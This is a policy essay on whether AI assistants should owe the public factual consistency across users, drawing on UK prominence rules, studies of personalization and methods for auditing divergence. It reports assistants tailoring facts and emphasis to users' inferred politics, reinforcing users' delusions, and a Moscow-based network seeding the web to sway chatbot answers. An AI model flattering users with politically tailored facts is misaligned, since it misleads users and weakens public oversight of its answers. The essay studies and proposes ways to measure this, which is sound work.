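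The government still has to decide who counts as trustworthy. DCMS suggests starting from the definition of a recognized news publisher in the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires an outlet to have editorial control, a standards code and a way to handle complaints. These procedural tests are harder for a minister to abuse than a test of truth. But two newspapers could pass them while one reported only the harm done by a tariff and the other only the benefits. The category may also grow. Mann (2026), in *UK plans trusted news source prominence*, reports that YouTube channels could one day become official public service media providers.

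In September, the US government asked Britain to withdraw any plan to make platforms amplify news this way. *US issues 'censorship' warning over UK plan to boost 'public service' news* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes the US warning that the plan could become a "mechanism for viewpoint-based censorship". The US government argued that making platforms boost the outlets a government prefers affects everyone else's reach much as removing their posts would.

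This argument came from a government whose own broadcasting regulator had threatened stations' licenses over their news coverage that March. It is still partly right, because space at the top of a feed is limited and raising one outlet lowers another. But people can still search for or share a lower-ranked post, which they can't do with one that a platform has removed.

The Next Web's *The US asked Britain to drop its plan to promote trusted news* lists five questions from the American submission, including who would choose the trustworthy outlets, whether excluded outlets could appeal, and what would stop officials' preferences from shaping the rankings. The history of the fairness doctrine suggests that Britain should have good answers to these questions before it legislates. The US also warns in the submission that authoritarian governments could cite the British rule to justify their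 own.

British publishers had different worries. The News Media Association, which represents newspapers, told the government that platforms would promote the BBC and ITV because that was easiest. A newspaper could then break a story and lose the audience for it to a broadcaster. The National Union of Journalists feared that giving public broadcasters automatic trusted status would put small independent publishers out of business. The BBC suggested using Britain's digital competition rules instead of a new prominence rule. Under those rules, the competition regulator has already ordered Google to give publishers more control over how its AI search features use their work.

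The News Media Association also doubted that prominence would work as well in a feed as on television. People can scroll past a news story in half a second, or read the headline and never open it. A rule that puts the same report in two people's feeds therefore can't ensure that either reads it.

### AI assistants under the radio rules

Britain has already applied carriage rules to AI assistants, though only for radio, while it still debates such rules for social media. Voice-controlled devices account for 18% of British radio listening, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the designation of Radio Selection Services* (2026). Station owners worried that Amazon, Google or Apple could charge for access, insert advertisements or send listeners to a different service.

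The Media Act 2024 lets ministers designate the most widely used voice assistants. According to Ofcom's *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025), a designated assistant must reliably play a British station's online stream when a user asks for it, using the stream the station prefers. The assistant can't charge the station, and it can't add its own advertisements unless the station agrees.

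Ofcom recommended designating Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri under new rules to protect UK radio. More than 700,000 people in Britain use each one to listen to internet radio. RadioToday's *Voice assistants move closer to radio regulation* (2026) reports that Ofcom then consulted on a code of practice and could take enforcement action against companies that break the rules. Ministers confirmed the three designations in November. RadioToday's *Alexa and Siri face new rules to protect UK radio* (2026) reports that the designations include Alexa+ and Google Gemini, and that the protections start in April 2027.

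The government decided that Alexa+, which uses generative AI, was an upgrade of the existing Alexa service and not a new product outside the rules. The terms of use hadn't changed, the experience was similar, and Amazon was expected to move most users over automatically. The government expected the same reasoning to apply when Gemini replaced Google Assistant. Other regulators may find this approach useful, because AI companies change their models and product names every few months, and a rule tied to one model would soon be obsolete.

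The radio duty is also easy to check. An inspector can ask for a station by name and hear whether it plays, and the result should be the same in every home in the country. That makes the duty a small consistency requirement, though it covers only access to stations. Alexa+ has to play Radio 4 for someone who asks for it, but the radio rules don't apply to its answer if the same person asks how a tariff affected the price of washing machines.

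### Prominence inside an answer

A government could extend prominence rules to those answers by requiring assistants to show a link to a public broadcaster or an official source whenever someone asks about the news. Every user could then reach the same report. But the paragraph above the link could still differ between users, and the Reuters Institute's click-through figures suggest that many people would read only that paragraph.

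Requiring the assistant to base its answer on the public broadcaster's report would reach more people, but the EBU and BBC asked for roughly that in their prompts and still found serious problems. Even if an assistant used the same BBC report for everyone, it could emphasize different facts for different users.

A common link would be most useful to people who already know they disagree. Two friends who had received different accounts of the tariff could open the same page and see which facts each had missed. Both would have to trust the page, though, and the loss of federal funding for NPR and PBS shows how hard it can be to maintain a source that both parties accept.

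## Should factual consistency across users be a public-interest obligation?

A public-interest obligation is a duty that a company owes to the public, whether or not its customers ask for it. The BBC's duty to report news accurately and impartially is an example. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a duty to give all users the same facts when they ask the same factual question. There are good arguments for such a duty, but the objections rule out its broadest versions.

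### The case for an obligation

Shared facts are a public good: everyone benefits from them, including people who did nothing to provide them. But no single user has much reason to supply them. A user who insists on seeing the same figures as other users gives up a more agreeable answer and barely changes public debate. The AI company has little reason either, because it earns money by pleasing its users, even if public debate suffers. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, so governments often step in.

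In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu predict that personalized AI will put each person in a private filter bubble and leave society "utterly incapable of making fruitful collective decisions". The differences that CITP measured in ChatGPT's answers are far smaller than that prediction implies. The public-good argument for a rule still holds if these smaller differences do enough harm to justify the rule's burden.

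Another argument is that nobody can correct an error they can't see. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, describes finding a false claim in Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. It said that DiResta's team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. DiResta reported the error, and Grokipedia fixed it about two weeks later. This worked because Grokipedia shows everyone the same page. If an assistant had made the claim only to users it took for conservatives, DiResta might have received an accurate answer and never learned of the error. Outside testing is harder for the same reason, since a journalist who questions ChatGPT from a personal account can't tell what other people would see if the answers depend on who is asking.

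Factual consistency matters more because a few companies have so much influence. According to the Pew Research Center, roughly one in four American adults use a chatbot every day, and most of them use one of a handful of products. People also tend to believe what chatbots tell them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes a study in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, before and after checking them with a chatbot. When the chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by about one point. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about the same amount. A company that can change so many people's beliefs arguably has a greater obligation to the public than a small website does.

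Users also have a claim to equal treatment. If two people ask the same assistant the same question, neither should get a worse answer because of their language or their inferred politics. Gardner, for example, found significant gaps between English and Spanish answers to election questions. A voter who gets the wrong deadline can lose the chance to vote. This argument would hold even if unequal answers had no effect on public debate.

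### The same answer can mislead everyone

A perfectly consistent assistant can still rely on bad sources. Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election questions involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. The text of 7.7% of the answers named one of these sites and no other source. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

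NewsGuard chose questions that involved these sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. It collected only 24 answers from each chatbot, which makes the ranking rough, though the range was wide, from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But NPR found something similar in October. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that when NPR asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann.

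ChatGPT would satisfy a consistency rule if it gave that answer to every voter in the district who asked, but the site's operators, whom NPR couldn't identify, would also have reached all those voters.

Plain errors raise a similar problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. Assistants did much better in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested them on emerging news under favorable conditions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, got about one question in 22 wrong. If those errors fell on different users at random, about one person in 22 would be wrong about any given fact, and the other 21 could correct them. But if everyone got identical answers, the whole public would be wrong about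 the same one fact in 22.

This is a good argument against making every answer identical, but a weaker one against limiting personalization. A rule against divergence would still allow random differences. Personalization, by contrast, tends to give the same error to people with the same politics, who may then have few friends able to correct them. Errors are also easier to find when they are uniform. NewsGuard could learn something about seven products from 168 answers, but it would need many more if each answer depended heavily on the user. A consistency rule could make efforts to improve assistants' accuracy easier to check, but it can't replace them.

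### Who would control the common answer?

If everyone gets the same answer, one successful attempt to corrupt it affects everyone. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network that already fills the web with false stories, more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade human readers. Search engines are vulnerable too, and in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they failed more often than chatbots.

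Political pressure is harder to filter out than propaganda. DiResta describes a fight over Wikipedia's rules about which sources are reliable. These rules also affect search engines and AI assistants, which rely on Wikipedia's articles. Republican politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, have demanded the names of Wikipedia's volunteer arbitrators and attacked its source rules. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticizes it, argues that its editors accept CNN and avoid The Federalist because of partisan bias.

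Musk built a rival to Wikipedia called Grokipedia, which launched with 855,279 articles and no human editors. DiResta cites an analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, who found that Grokipedia copies or paraphrases much of Wikipedia but uses different sources on controversial topics. Nearly 22% of its articles on those topics cite sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's.

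DiResta prefers Wikipedia because its rules are public and anyone can argue with an editor. Sanger would presumably reply that the people who win those arguments have political views too. Neither position is a good reason to let a government settle the matter. People would have even more reason to fight over an official list of acceptable facts or sources for every assistant than over Wikipedia's rules, and the fairness doctrine was easy enough to abuse without such a list.

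A consistency rule doesn't need a list of approved facts. It could require each company's answers to match one another and let the company choose its sources. Grok and ChatGPT could then disagree about a tariff, as long as each gave its own Democratic and Republican users the same account. Companies already face political pressure, and this rule wouldn't end it. In 2016, Facebook fired the editors of its "Trending Topics" feature after allegations that they were biased against conservatives, and left the feature to an algorithm, which then promoted conspiracy theories. But a rule that names no facts would give officials less to fight over.

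### When people want or need different answers

Many people would choose an assistant that shares their politics. In a second experiment, He and colleagues had participants choose between two fact-checking chatbots after seeing examples of the news outlets each used. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People are free to buy partisan newspapers, so it is hard to see why they shouldn't be free to use a partisan assistant.

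However, users can choose a viewpoint without choosing different facts. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, has an AI search tool that cited almost only right-leaning outlets when DiResta tried it. DiResta still calls it the most honest of the alternatives to Wikipedia, because it isn't presented as neutral. When DiResta asked whether the 2020 election was stolen, the tool answered no, because the Fox News articles it relied on had acknowledged that the election wasn't stolen.

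There are also limits to what a preference can justify. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. An assistant that respected this user's preference would have to give false medical information.

The objection also applies only to people who made a choice. A person who selects a conservative assistant from a menu knows what they are getting, unlike someone whose assistant has inferred their politics from an old question about a hunting license. Respect for users' choices is a reason to let companies supply viewpoints that people ask for, but not viewpoints that nobody requested.

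People in different circumstances can also need different facts. States United points out that registration deadlines, mail ballot procedures and polling places vary between states and even between precincts. An assistant that gave every American the same deadline would mislead most of them. An assistant explaining tariffs to a ten-year-old has to leave out most of what it would tell an economist.

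Consistency across languages is more complicated, because someone has to choose the source of the standard answer. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked models in English about people and events from various countries. They compared the claims in the answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries compared, and did not reflect the local articles more for any of them. A company that used its English answers as the standard everywhere would spread this imbalance to people who ask in other languages.

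A rule could avoid most of these problems by comparing similar users who support different parties. Two voters in the same county, of similar age and expertise, who ask in the same language, should get the same deadline and the same account of the tariff. A company could still abuse the allowance for expertise by claiming that it had simplified an answer when it had removed an inconvenient fact. That would be easier to detect if the omissions consistently favored the user's own side.

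### What a rule for each company would miss

Requiring each company to keep facts consistent across its users wouldn't stop Republicans and Democrats from using different assistants, and there is some evidence that they do. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes earlier research on people who ask AI accounts on X to check a post, which found that those who asked Grok skewed Republican and those who asked Perplexity skewed Democratic.

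So far, this sorting seems limited. The market-research firm EMI found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, which makes it one of the few sources of information that both groups use heavily. A rule requiring consistency within each company's assistant would therefore cover a large audience from both parties. The assistants are also fairly similar to one another. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which tested six chatbots on issues in Sweden's election, found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took relatively similar positions. GPT differed mainly by being more neutral, and Grok differed on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

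If more people chose their assistant by party, a rule that each company give all its users the same facts would protect less of the shared baseline. But anyone can compare two companies' apps and see where they differ. Those differences also limit the reach of a politician or propagandist, because corrupting one assistant doesn't corrupt the others. A rule that made every company give the same facts would keep the baseline shared even if people chose by party, but it would remove this protection.

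### Is uniformity itself harmful?

Some calls for consistency assume that people used to share more facts than they do now. DiResta writes that the search engine filter bubbles of 2011 "still floated atop a mostly shared basis of fact". That may overstate how much people shared, since many Americans in past surveys weren't sure which news stories were true or couldn't identify the Kyoto accords. Where people did share a baseline, it sometimes excluded others, as when the television station WLBT allegedly kept Black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, off the air.

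Advocates of a duty can still argue that a broader baseline would be useful, whether or not one existed before. But the Jackson example suggests that uniformity can do harm even when every statement is true.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) make a related argument about AI in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, drawing on philosophers who think varied groups are better at finding mistakes because people with different knowledge notice different things. An assistant can weaken this advantage by always choosing the same correct answer. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200.

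Different companies' models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models open-ended tasks, such as writing a metaphor about time, and used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between two models ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports the same effect across 13 languages.

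Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret, because two responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, which makes them look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs with different ideas scored above 80%, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was probably real.

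In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the scoring problem by asking 105 models for one-word answers. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them.

Metaphors and trees are a long way from tariffs. Wright and colleagues' study is more relevant because it counted claims about the world. They collected 1.7 million responses on 155 topics from 27 models, split them into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated an effective number of different claims from the share *p* of each group:

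*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

If two claims appear equally often, *D* is 2. If one makes up 90% of the total and the other 10%, *D* is only about 1.4, because the rarer claim adds little variety.

GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results on each topic. Models became more varied over time in every family except Qwen, and they were more varied when they could draw on web pages. The comparison slightly overstates the variety people get from search, since few read 40 results. Still, a public that gets its facts from one assistant will probably encounter a narrower range than one that reads widely.

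Models can also share errors. Kim and colleagues, cited earlier, found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies. But shared errors may be rare on questions with clear answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all failed on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 math problems. The researchers had graded two of those six questions wrongly. Models also agree on many political judgments. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that when two models judged the same presidential action on the same day, one approved and the other disapproved in only about 4% of cases.

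This convergence happened without a consistency rule, so a rule wouldn't be its main cause. A rule could still make it worse if applied to open-ended questions, where variety is valuable and there is no single correct answer. It would do much less harm if applied to questions such as what the unemployment rate was last month.

Personalization is also a poor way to preserve variety. Variety helps people find mistakes when they encounter something they would otherwise have missed. A personalized assistant may produce many different answers across a population while showing each person mostly what they already believe. It would be better to include more variety in each answer and show that answer to everyone.

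The bigger risk is that companies would comply by saying less. An assistant that gave everyone the same two bland sentences about tariffs would be consistent but nearly useless. Broadcasters may have responded similarly to the fairness doctrine.

### Three possible duties

"Consistency" could mean at least three different duties. A duty not to contradict would stop an assistant from telling one user that a tariff raised washing machine prices and another that it didn't. A duty not to omit selectively would stop it from leaving out the price rise because of who was asking. A duty to disclose differences would let it tailor the answer, but make the company reveal that it had done so. The four arguments for an obligation support these duties to different degrees:

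| Argument | Not to contradict | Not to omit selectively | To disclose differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts are a public good | Strong: people can't share facts that conflict | Strongest: people have to encounter the same facts | Weak: users still lack the missing facts |
| Private errors escape correction | Moderate: one test reveals the claim everyone gets | Moderate: one test reveals more of what everyone sees | Strongest: outsiders learn where to look |
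| A few companies have great influence | Strong: they can't spread rival claims | Mixed: regulators may gain influence instead | Strong: the public sees how they use it |
| Users deserve equal treatment | Strong | Strong, if the omission depends on politics | Moderate: users can ask for the other version |

The duty not to contradict is the easiest to defend because a regulator would only have to decide whether two claims were incompatible, not which one was true. Even professionals often disagree about what is true. *Fact-check?* cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. The duty would also still let assistants give users local deadlines, simpler explanations and the viewpoints they choose. But it might not change much, since researchers have mostly found differences in slant and emphasis. CyberScoop's *AI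 is getting better at election facts* describes chatbots that avoid the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters incomplete information.

A duty not to omit facts selectively would do more for the shared baseline of facts, but nearly every objection applies to it. Every answer omits almost everything, so someone would have to decide which facts matter, and that person would face political pressure. A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. It would forbid companies from leaving out facts because of a user's stated or inferred politics, unless the user asked for a viewpoint. The regulator could check compliance by comparing the answers Democrats and Republicans receive, without writing a list of required facts. This version is worth considering for factual questions, but extending it to advice or open-ended discussion would be a mistake.

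Disclosure interferes least with what assistants can say, and people could still choose a partisan assistant. But it may do little for the people who read the answers. In He and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots marked left-leaning sources in blue and right-leaning sources in red, yet participants still moved toward the chatbots' wrong verdicts. The experiments didn't include a version without the colors, so the colors may have helped somewhat. Disclosure would probably be more useful to journalists and researchers, who could use it to decide which answers to compare.

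## How could a regulator measure divergence across millions of users?

To enforce a consistency duty, a regulator would have to show that an assistant's answers depend on who is asking. Some of the difference between a Democrat's answer and a Republican's is sampling variation, so finding a difference isn't enough.

### Subtracting the noise

To calculate divergence, the regulator takes the average distance between different users' answers and subtracts the average distance between one user's repeated answers:

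Divergence = mean *d*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − mean *d*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ′)

Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the answers two users get to the same question, *a*ᵢ′ is a second answer to the first user, and *d* measures how far apart two answers are. In the example below, *d* is 0 if two answers make exactly the same claims and 1 if they share no claims.

Suppose Dana asks an assistant twice how a tariff has affected prices, and Lee asks once.

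| Claim | Dana, first answer | Dana, second answer | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported washing machines cost 12% more. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domestic makers have raised prices too. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overall inflation has barely moved. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some foreign suppliers have cut prices on other goods. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dryers cost more as well. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The tariff took effect in January. | Yes | No | No |
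| The tariff rate is 20%. | No | Yes | No |
| Domestic makers have hired more workers. | No | No | Yes |

Dana's first answer and Lee's answer contain seven distinct claims between them and share four, so their overlap (the Jaccard similarity) is 4/7, or 0.57. Dana's two answers also contain seven distinct claims but share five, an overlap of 0.71. Subtracting each overlap from 1 gives distances of 0.43 and 0.29, so the excess divergence is 0.14. Sampling variation accounts for two-thirds of the distance between Dana's first answer and Lee's, and without Dana's second answer, a researcher would have attributed all of it to personalization.

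Comparing one pair of users can't prove that the assistant consistently gives them different facts, since Lee's answer may have left out the dryers by chance. The regulator has to average over many users and questions, and collect repeated answers for both Lee and Dana.

The idea predates chatbots. *Know Your Personalization*, a 2012 study of web search, describes repeatedly sending the same queries with and without a user's profile until the accumulated difference is too large to be due to chance.

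Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, applied the same subtraction to 50 health questions, but compared ways of reaching a model instead of users. They sent each question three times through ChatGPT and three times through the application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. Two GPT-5.4 answers from the same route shared only 17% to 18% of the web pages they cited, and two from different routes shared 10.9%. Most of the difference in sources was therefore chance. The medical concepts in the answers were much more stable, with an overlap of 0.62 within a route and 0.59 across routes.

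Users can have few facts in common even when divergence is zero. If an assistant picks its facts at random from a huge pool, two answers might overlap by an average of only 0.2, whether they go to the same user or to different users. Subtracting one average from the other gives zero, which shows that the assistant isn't personalizing its facts but hides the low overlap. A regulator that cares about the shared factual baseline should therefore publish both averages as well as the difference.

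The formula also counts useful personalization, such as local deadlines. To isolate the effect of politics, a regulator could pair similar users and compare the average distance in Democrat-Republican pairs with the average in same-party pairs.

### What to compare

Researchers have four main ways to measure the distance between two answers, and each can miss differences that matter.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
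|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. | Whether the facts changed or only the wording. |
| Claim overlap | A model splits each answer into separate claims and counts the shared ones. | The order of the claims and how much each one matters. |
| Contradiction detection | A model checks whether the claims in two answers can both be true. | Omissions, because two answers about different things never conflict. |
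| Slant rating | Judges place each answer on a scale from left to right. | Which facts each answer contains. |

Text similarity is the least expensive way to measure divergence, but also the least suited to enforcing a legal duty. "The tariff raised prices by 12%" and "the tariff did not raise prices" can score as close matches because they use nearly the same words. Two answers that contain the same facts can score as far apart if one is written for a child and the other for an economist.

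Claim overlap comes closest to measuring what a shared baseline requires. The main difficulty is deciding when two sentences make the same claim. A model might fail to match "12% more" with "about an eighth more," for example. If such mistakes are random, they also affect repeated answers, so the subtraction removes most of them. But if the model consistently fails to match simple wording with technical wording, users who get simpler answers will seem to get different facts.

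A regulator could combine claim overlap with contradiction detection, and record where in the answer each claim appears to pick up differences in emphasis.

Someone also has to check the software against human judgment. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) re-examined answers that Cen and colleagues had collected before the 2024 election, when models were told, for example, that the user was a Democrat. The original study measured text similarity, which left open whether the substance of the answers had changed. Emmenegger and colleagues collected 14,400 ratings from 5,760 people, who judged how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, ignoring superficial differences in wording and format.

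No regulator can afford to have people rate every answer, so the researchers use a few human ratings to correct the scores of a cheap AI judge. Suppose the judge scores all 186 pairs in a comparison, and their similarity averages 0.80. People rate 40 of those pairs and give them an average of 0.74, while the judge gave the same 40 an average of 0.81. The judge's scores are 0.07 too high, so the corrected average for all 186 pairs is 0.73. The method also uses human ratings from other comparisons to estimate the judge's typical errors, which narrows the margin of error when ratings are scarce.

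Emmenegger and colleagues point out that no statistical method can decide how different two answers have to be before anyone should worry.

### The ConsistencyAI benchmark

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that began at a Duke University hackathon, is the most direct attempt so far to measure factual consistency. It tested 25 models on 15 topics, including border security, housing costs and COVID-19 vaccines, using 100 invented people from a dataset designed to match the American population. Each of the 37,500 queries gave a model one person's details, such as age, sex, education and occupation, and asked for five facts on one topic.

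Software converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, the researchers compared the responses to every pair of personas using cosine similarity:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors *u* and *v*. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction, and it falls as they point further apart. Each model's score was the average over pairs and topics. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest, 0.9137, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 0.6719. The mean was 0.8555.

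These scores don't show how much of the difference came from the personas, so the researchers added a control. Each model answered one question about the health effects of genetically modified food 100 times for the same persona. On text similarity, 20 of the 25 models were less consistent across personas than with the repeated persona. The researchers also compared the named entities in each response, such as agencies and scientific bodies. By this measure, only 14 models were less consistent across personas.

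If personas had no effect, each model would be about equally likely to land on either side. At least 20 of the 25 models would then land on the predicted side about once in 500 tries, and at least 14 would about once in three. This calculation treats the models as independent, but models from the same company are not. So there is good evidence that personas changed the text of the answers, and almost none that they changed which organizations the answers mentioned. Banyas and colleagues conclude that models mostly shifted their emphasis. Named entities are an imperfect stand-in for facts, though, because two answers can both cite the Food and Drug Administration and report different findings.

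The control is the benchmark's weakest part. It covers one topic and one persona, but models may vary more on some topics than on others, even for a single user. Average similarity on genetically modified food was 0.8720, higher than the overall mean. If the researchers compared the control with each model's average over all 15 topics, some of the apparent effect of personas came from the topics. A better design would repeat every topic for several personas.

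The ranking also uses the raw scores, before any subtraction, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have come last because it tailored its facts to each persona or because its answers vary a lot regardless of persona. Errors explain some low scores. Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 0.4880 on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the lowest result for any model on any topic, but 48 of its responses on that topic were errors.

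Some of the measured divergence was probably desirable. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question about border security, personas under 21 got simpler responses with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. The text-similarity score counted this as inconsistency, whether or not the facts were the same. Qwen3-Max's answers to the same question are more worrying. The personas whose answers began with enforcement had an average age of 39 and were about half women, while those whose answers began with the border's geography had an average age of 21 and were 64% women.

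Finally, the researchers used the mean score, 0.8555, as the pass mark because they wanted companies to compete to beat it. Nine models fell below it, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, missed by 0.001. But an average makes a poor legal standard. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been left out, the mean would have been about 0.863, and three more models would have failed with the same answers. If every company made its assistant less consistent, the pass mark would fall too.

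A regulator could fix most of these problems fairly cheaply. The code is public, and the researchers had $700 in API credits, or about two cents per query.

### How many answers are enough?

A regulator can measure divergence across millions of users from a sample of answers, much as an opinion poll does. The number of answers it needs depends on the size of the effect and hardly at all on the size of the population.

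CITP found that memory moved answers by 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. Suppose a regulator wants to detect a difference that small between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The standard formula gives the number of independent answers it needs from each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Detecting smaller effects takes many more answers. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would need about 6,300 per group.

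CITP needed only 160 people because it compared each person's answers with and without memory. This removes the differences between people and between questions, which would otherwise hide a small effect. A regulator should use the same design wherever it can.

Twenty answers from one account provide less information than twenty from different accounts, because answers from one account all depend on the same profile. If each user answers 20 questions and the answers within an account have a correlation of 0.1, the standard statistical correction multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. The regulator would then need about 4,550 answers per group, from about 230 users. Separate results for ten topics in two languages would require 20 times as many answers.

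These calculations concern averages, which can hide the cases that do the most harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 leaves out a crucial fact because of the user's politics. If people asked 100 million questions like these, that would affect 100,000 answers. A regulator that checked 1,570 answers would still have about a 20% chance of finding no such case, and it would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

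OpenAI's test of whether ChatGPT's answers depend on users' names shows how a low overall rate can hide a higher rate on some tasks. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to randomly chosen English requests. But for requests to write a story, the rate for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%.

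A regulator should therefore report results by topic, along with the share of answers that shift by a large amount. Some answers will shift that far by chance, so it has to subtract their share here too. If 3% of personalized answers are at least 2 points away from the unpersonalized ones on a slant scale, and 1% of repeated answers are that far apart, personalization accounts for large shifts in about 2% of answers.

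### Testing the model or the app

The easiest way to collect thousands of answers is to run a persona audit through an API. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, a free tool for such audits. TRACE runs a model inside open-source software that supplies the instructions, search tools and memories, and it records everything the model receives. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 midterms. The search results for each question stayed the same while the memories about the user changed. A memory that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Memories that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media each moved citations to the political right. The distrust memory also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories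 by 6.3 points.

This is strong evidence that a short note about a user can change an assistant's sources. Other designs can separate the influence of a profile from that of earlier conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes tests of 13 combinations of the two on the same 3,298 prompts. In one combination, the model reads a long technical conversation but gets no information about the user. If its answers still change, the cause is the amount of text, not the user's identity.

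But most people use an app, which adds its own instructions, filters and tools to the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their apps and their APIs within seconds of each other. They used new accounts with memory turned off. Across seven systems and nine tests, the API versions were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the apps. When the researchers repeated a question, two API answers were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the apps.

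The systems also ranked differently in the API than in the app. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On a general knowledge test where all the systems scored close together, the correlation was only 0.11. A regulator that ranked assistants by API results could easily name the wrong company as the worst.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the apps. Adding the publicly known parts of the apps' hidden instructions brought consistency close to the apps' level but barely narrowed the gap in accuracy. Changing the randomness settings didn't help either. Like an outside auditor, the researchers couldn't confirm that each app ran exactly the same version of the model as its API, so version differences may explain some of the gap.

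A regulator can't apply a standard correction to API results, because the gap between the API and the app doesn't always go the same way. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as it did in ChatGPT. For GPT-5, the app was somewhat worse than the API. Pu and colleagues found a similar reversal in how hard the answers were to read. Kirgis and colleagues also tested one API model twice, two months apart, and its behavior reversed completely, so test results can evidently go out of date within two months.

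Apps add randomness beyond what the API shows. If researchers collect different users' answers from an app but estimate sampling variation through the API, they will subtract too little and overestimate personalization. Both measurements have to come from the same product at about the same time.

This affects how to read an earlier study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), in which 800 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models suggested Tesla in 93% of API answers but only 35% of answers to real users. Personalization probably explains some of that difference, but the apps' built-in instructions and randomness may explain the rest.

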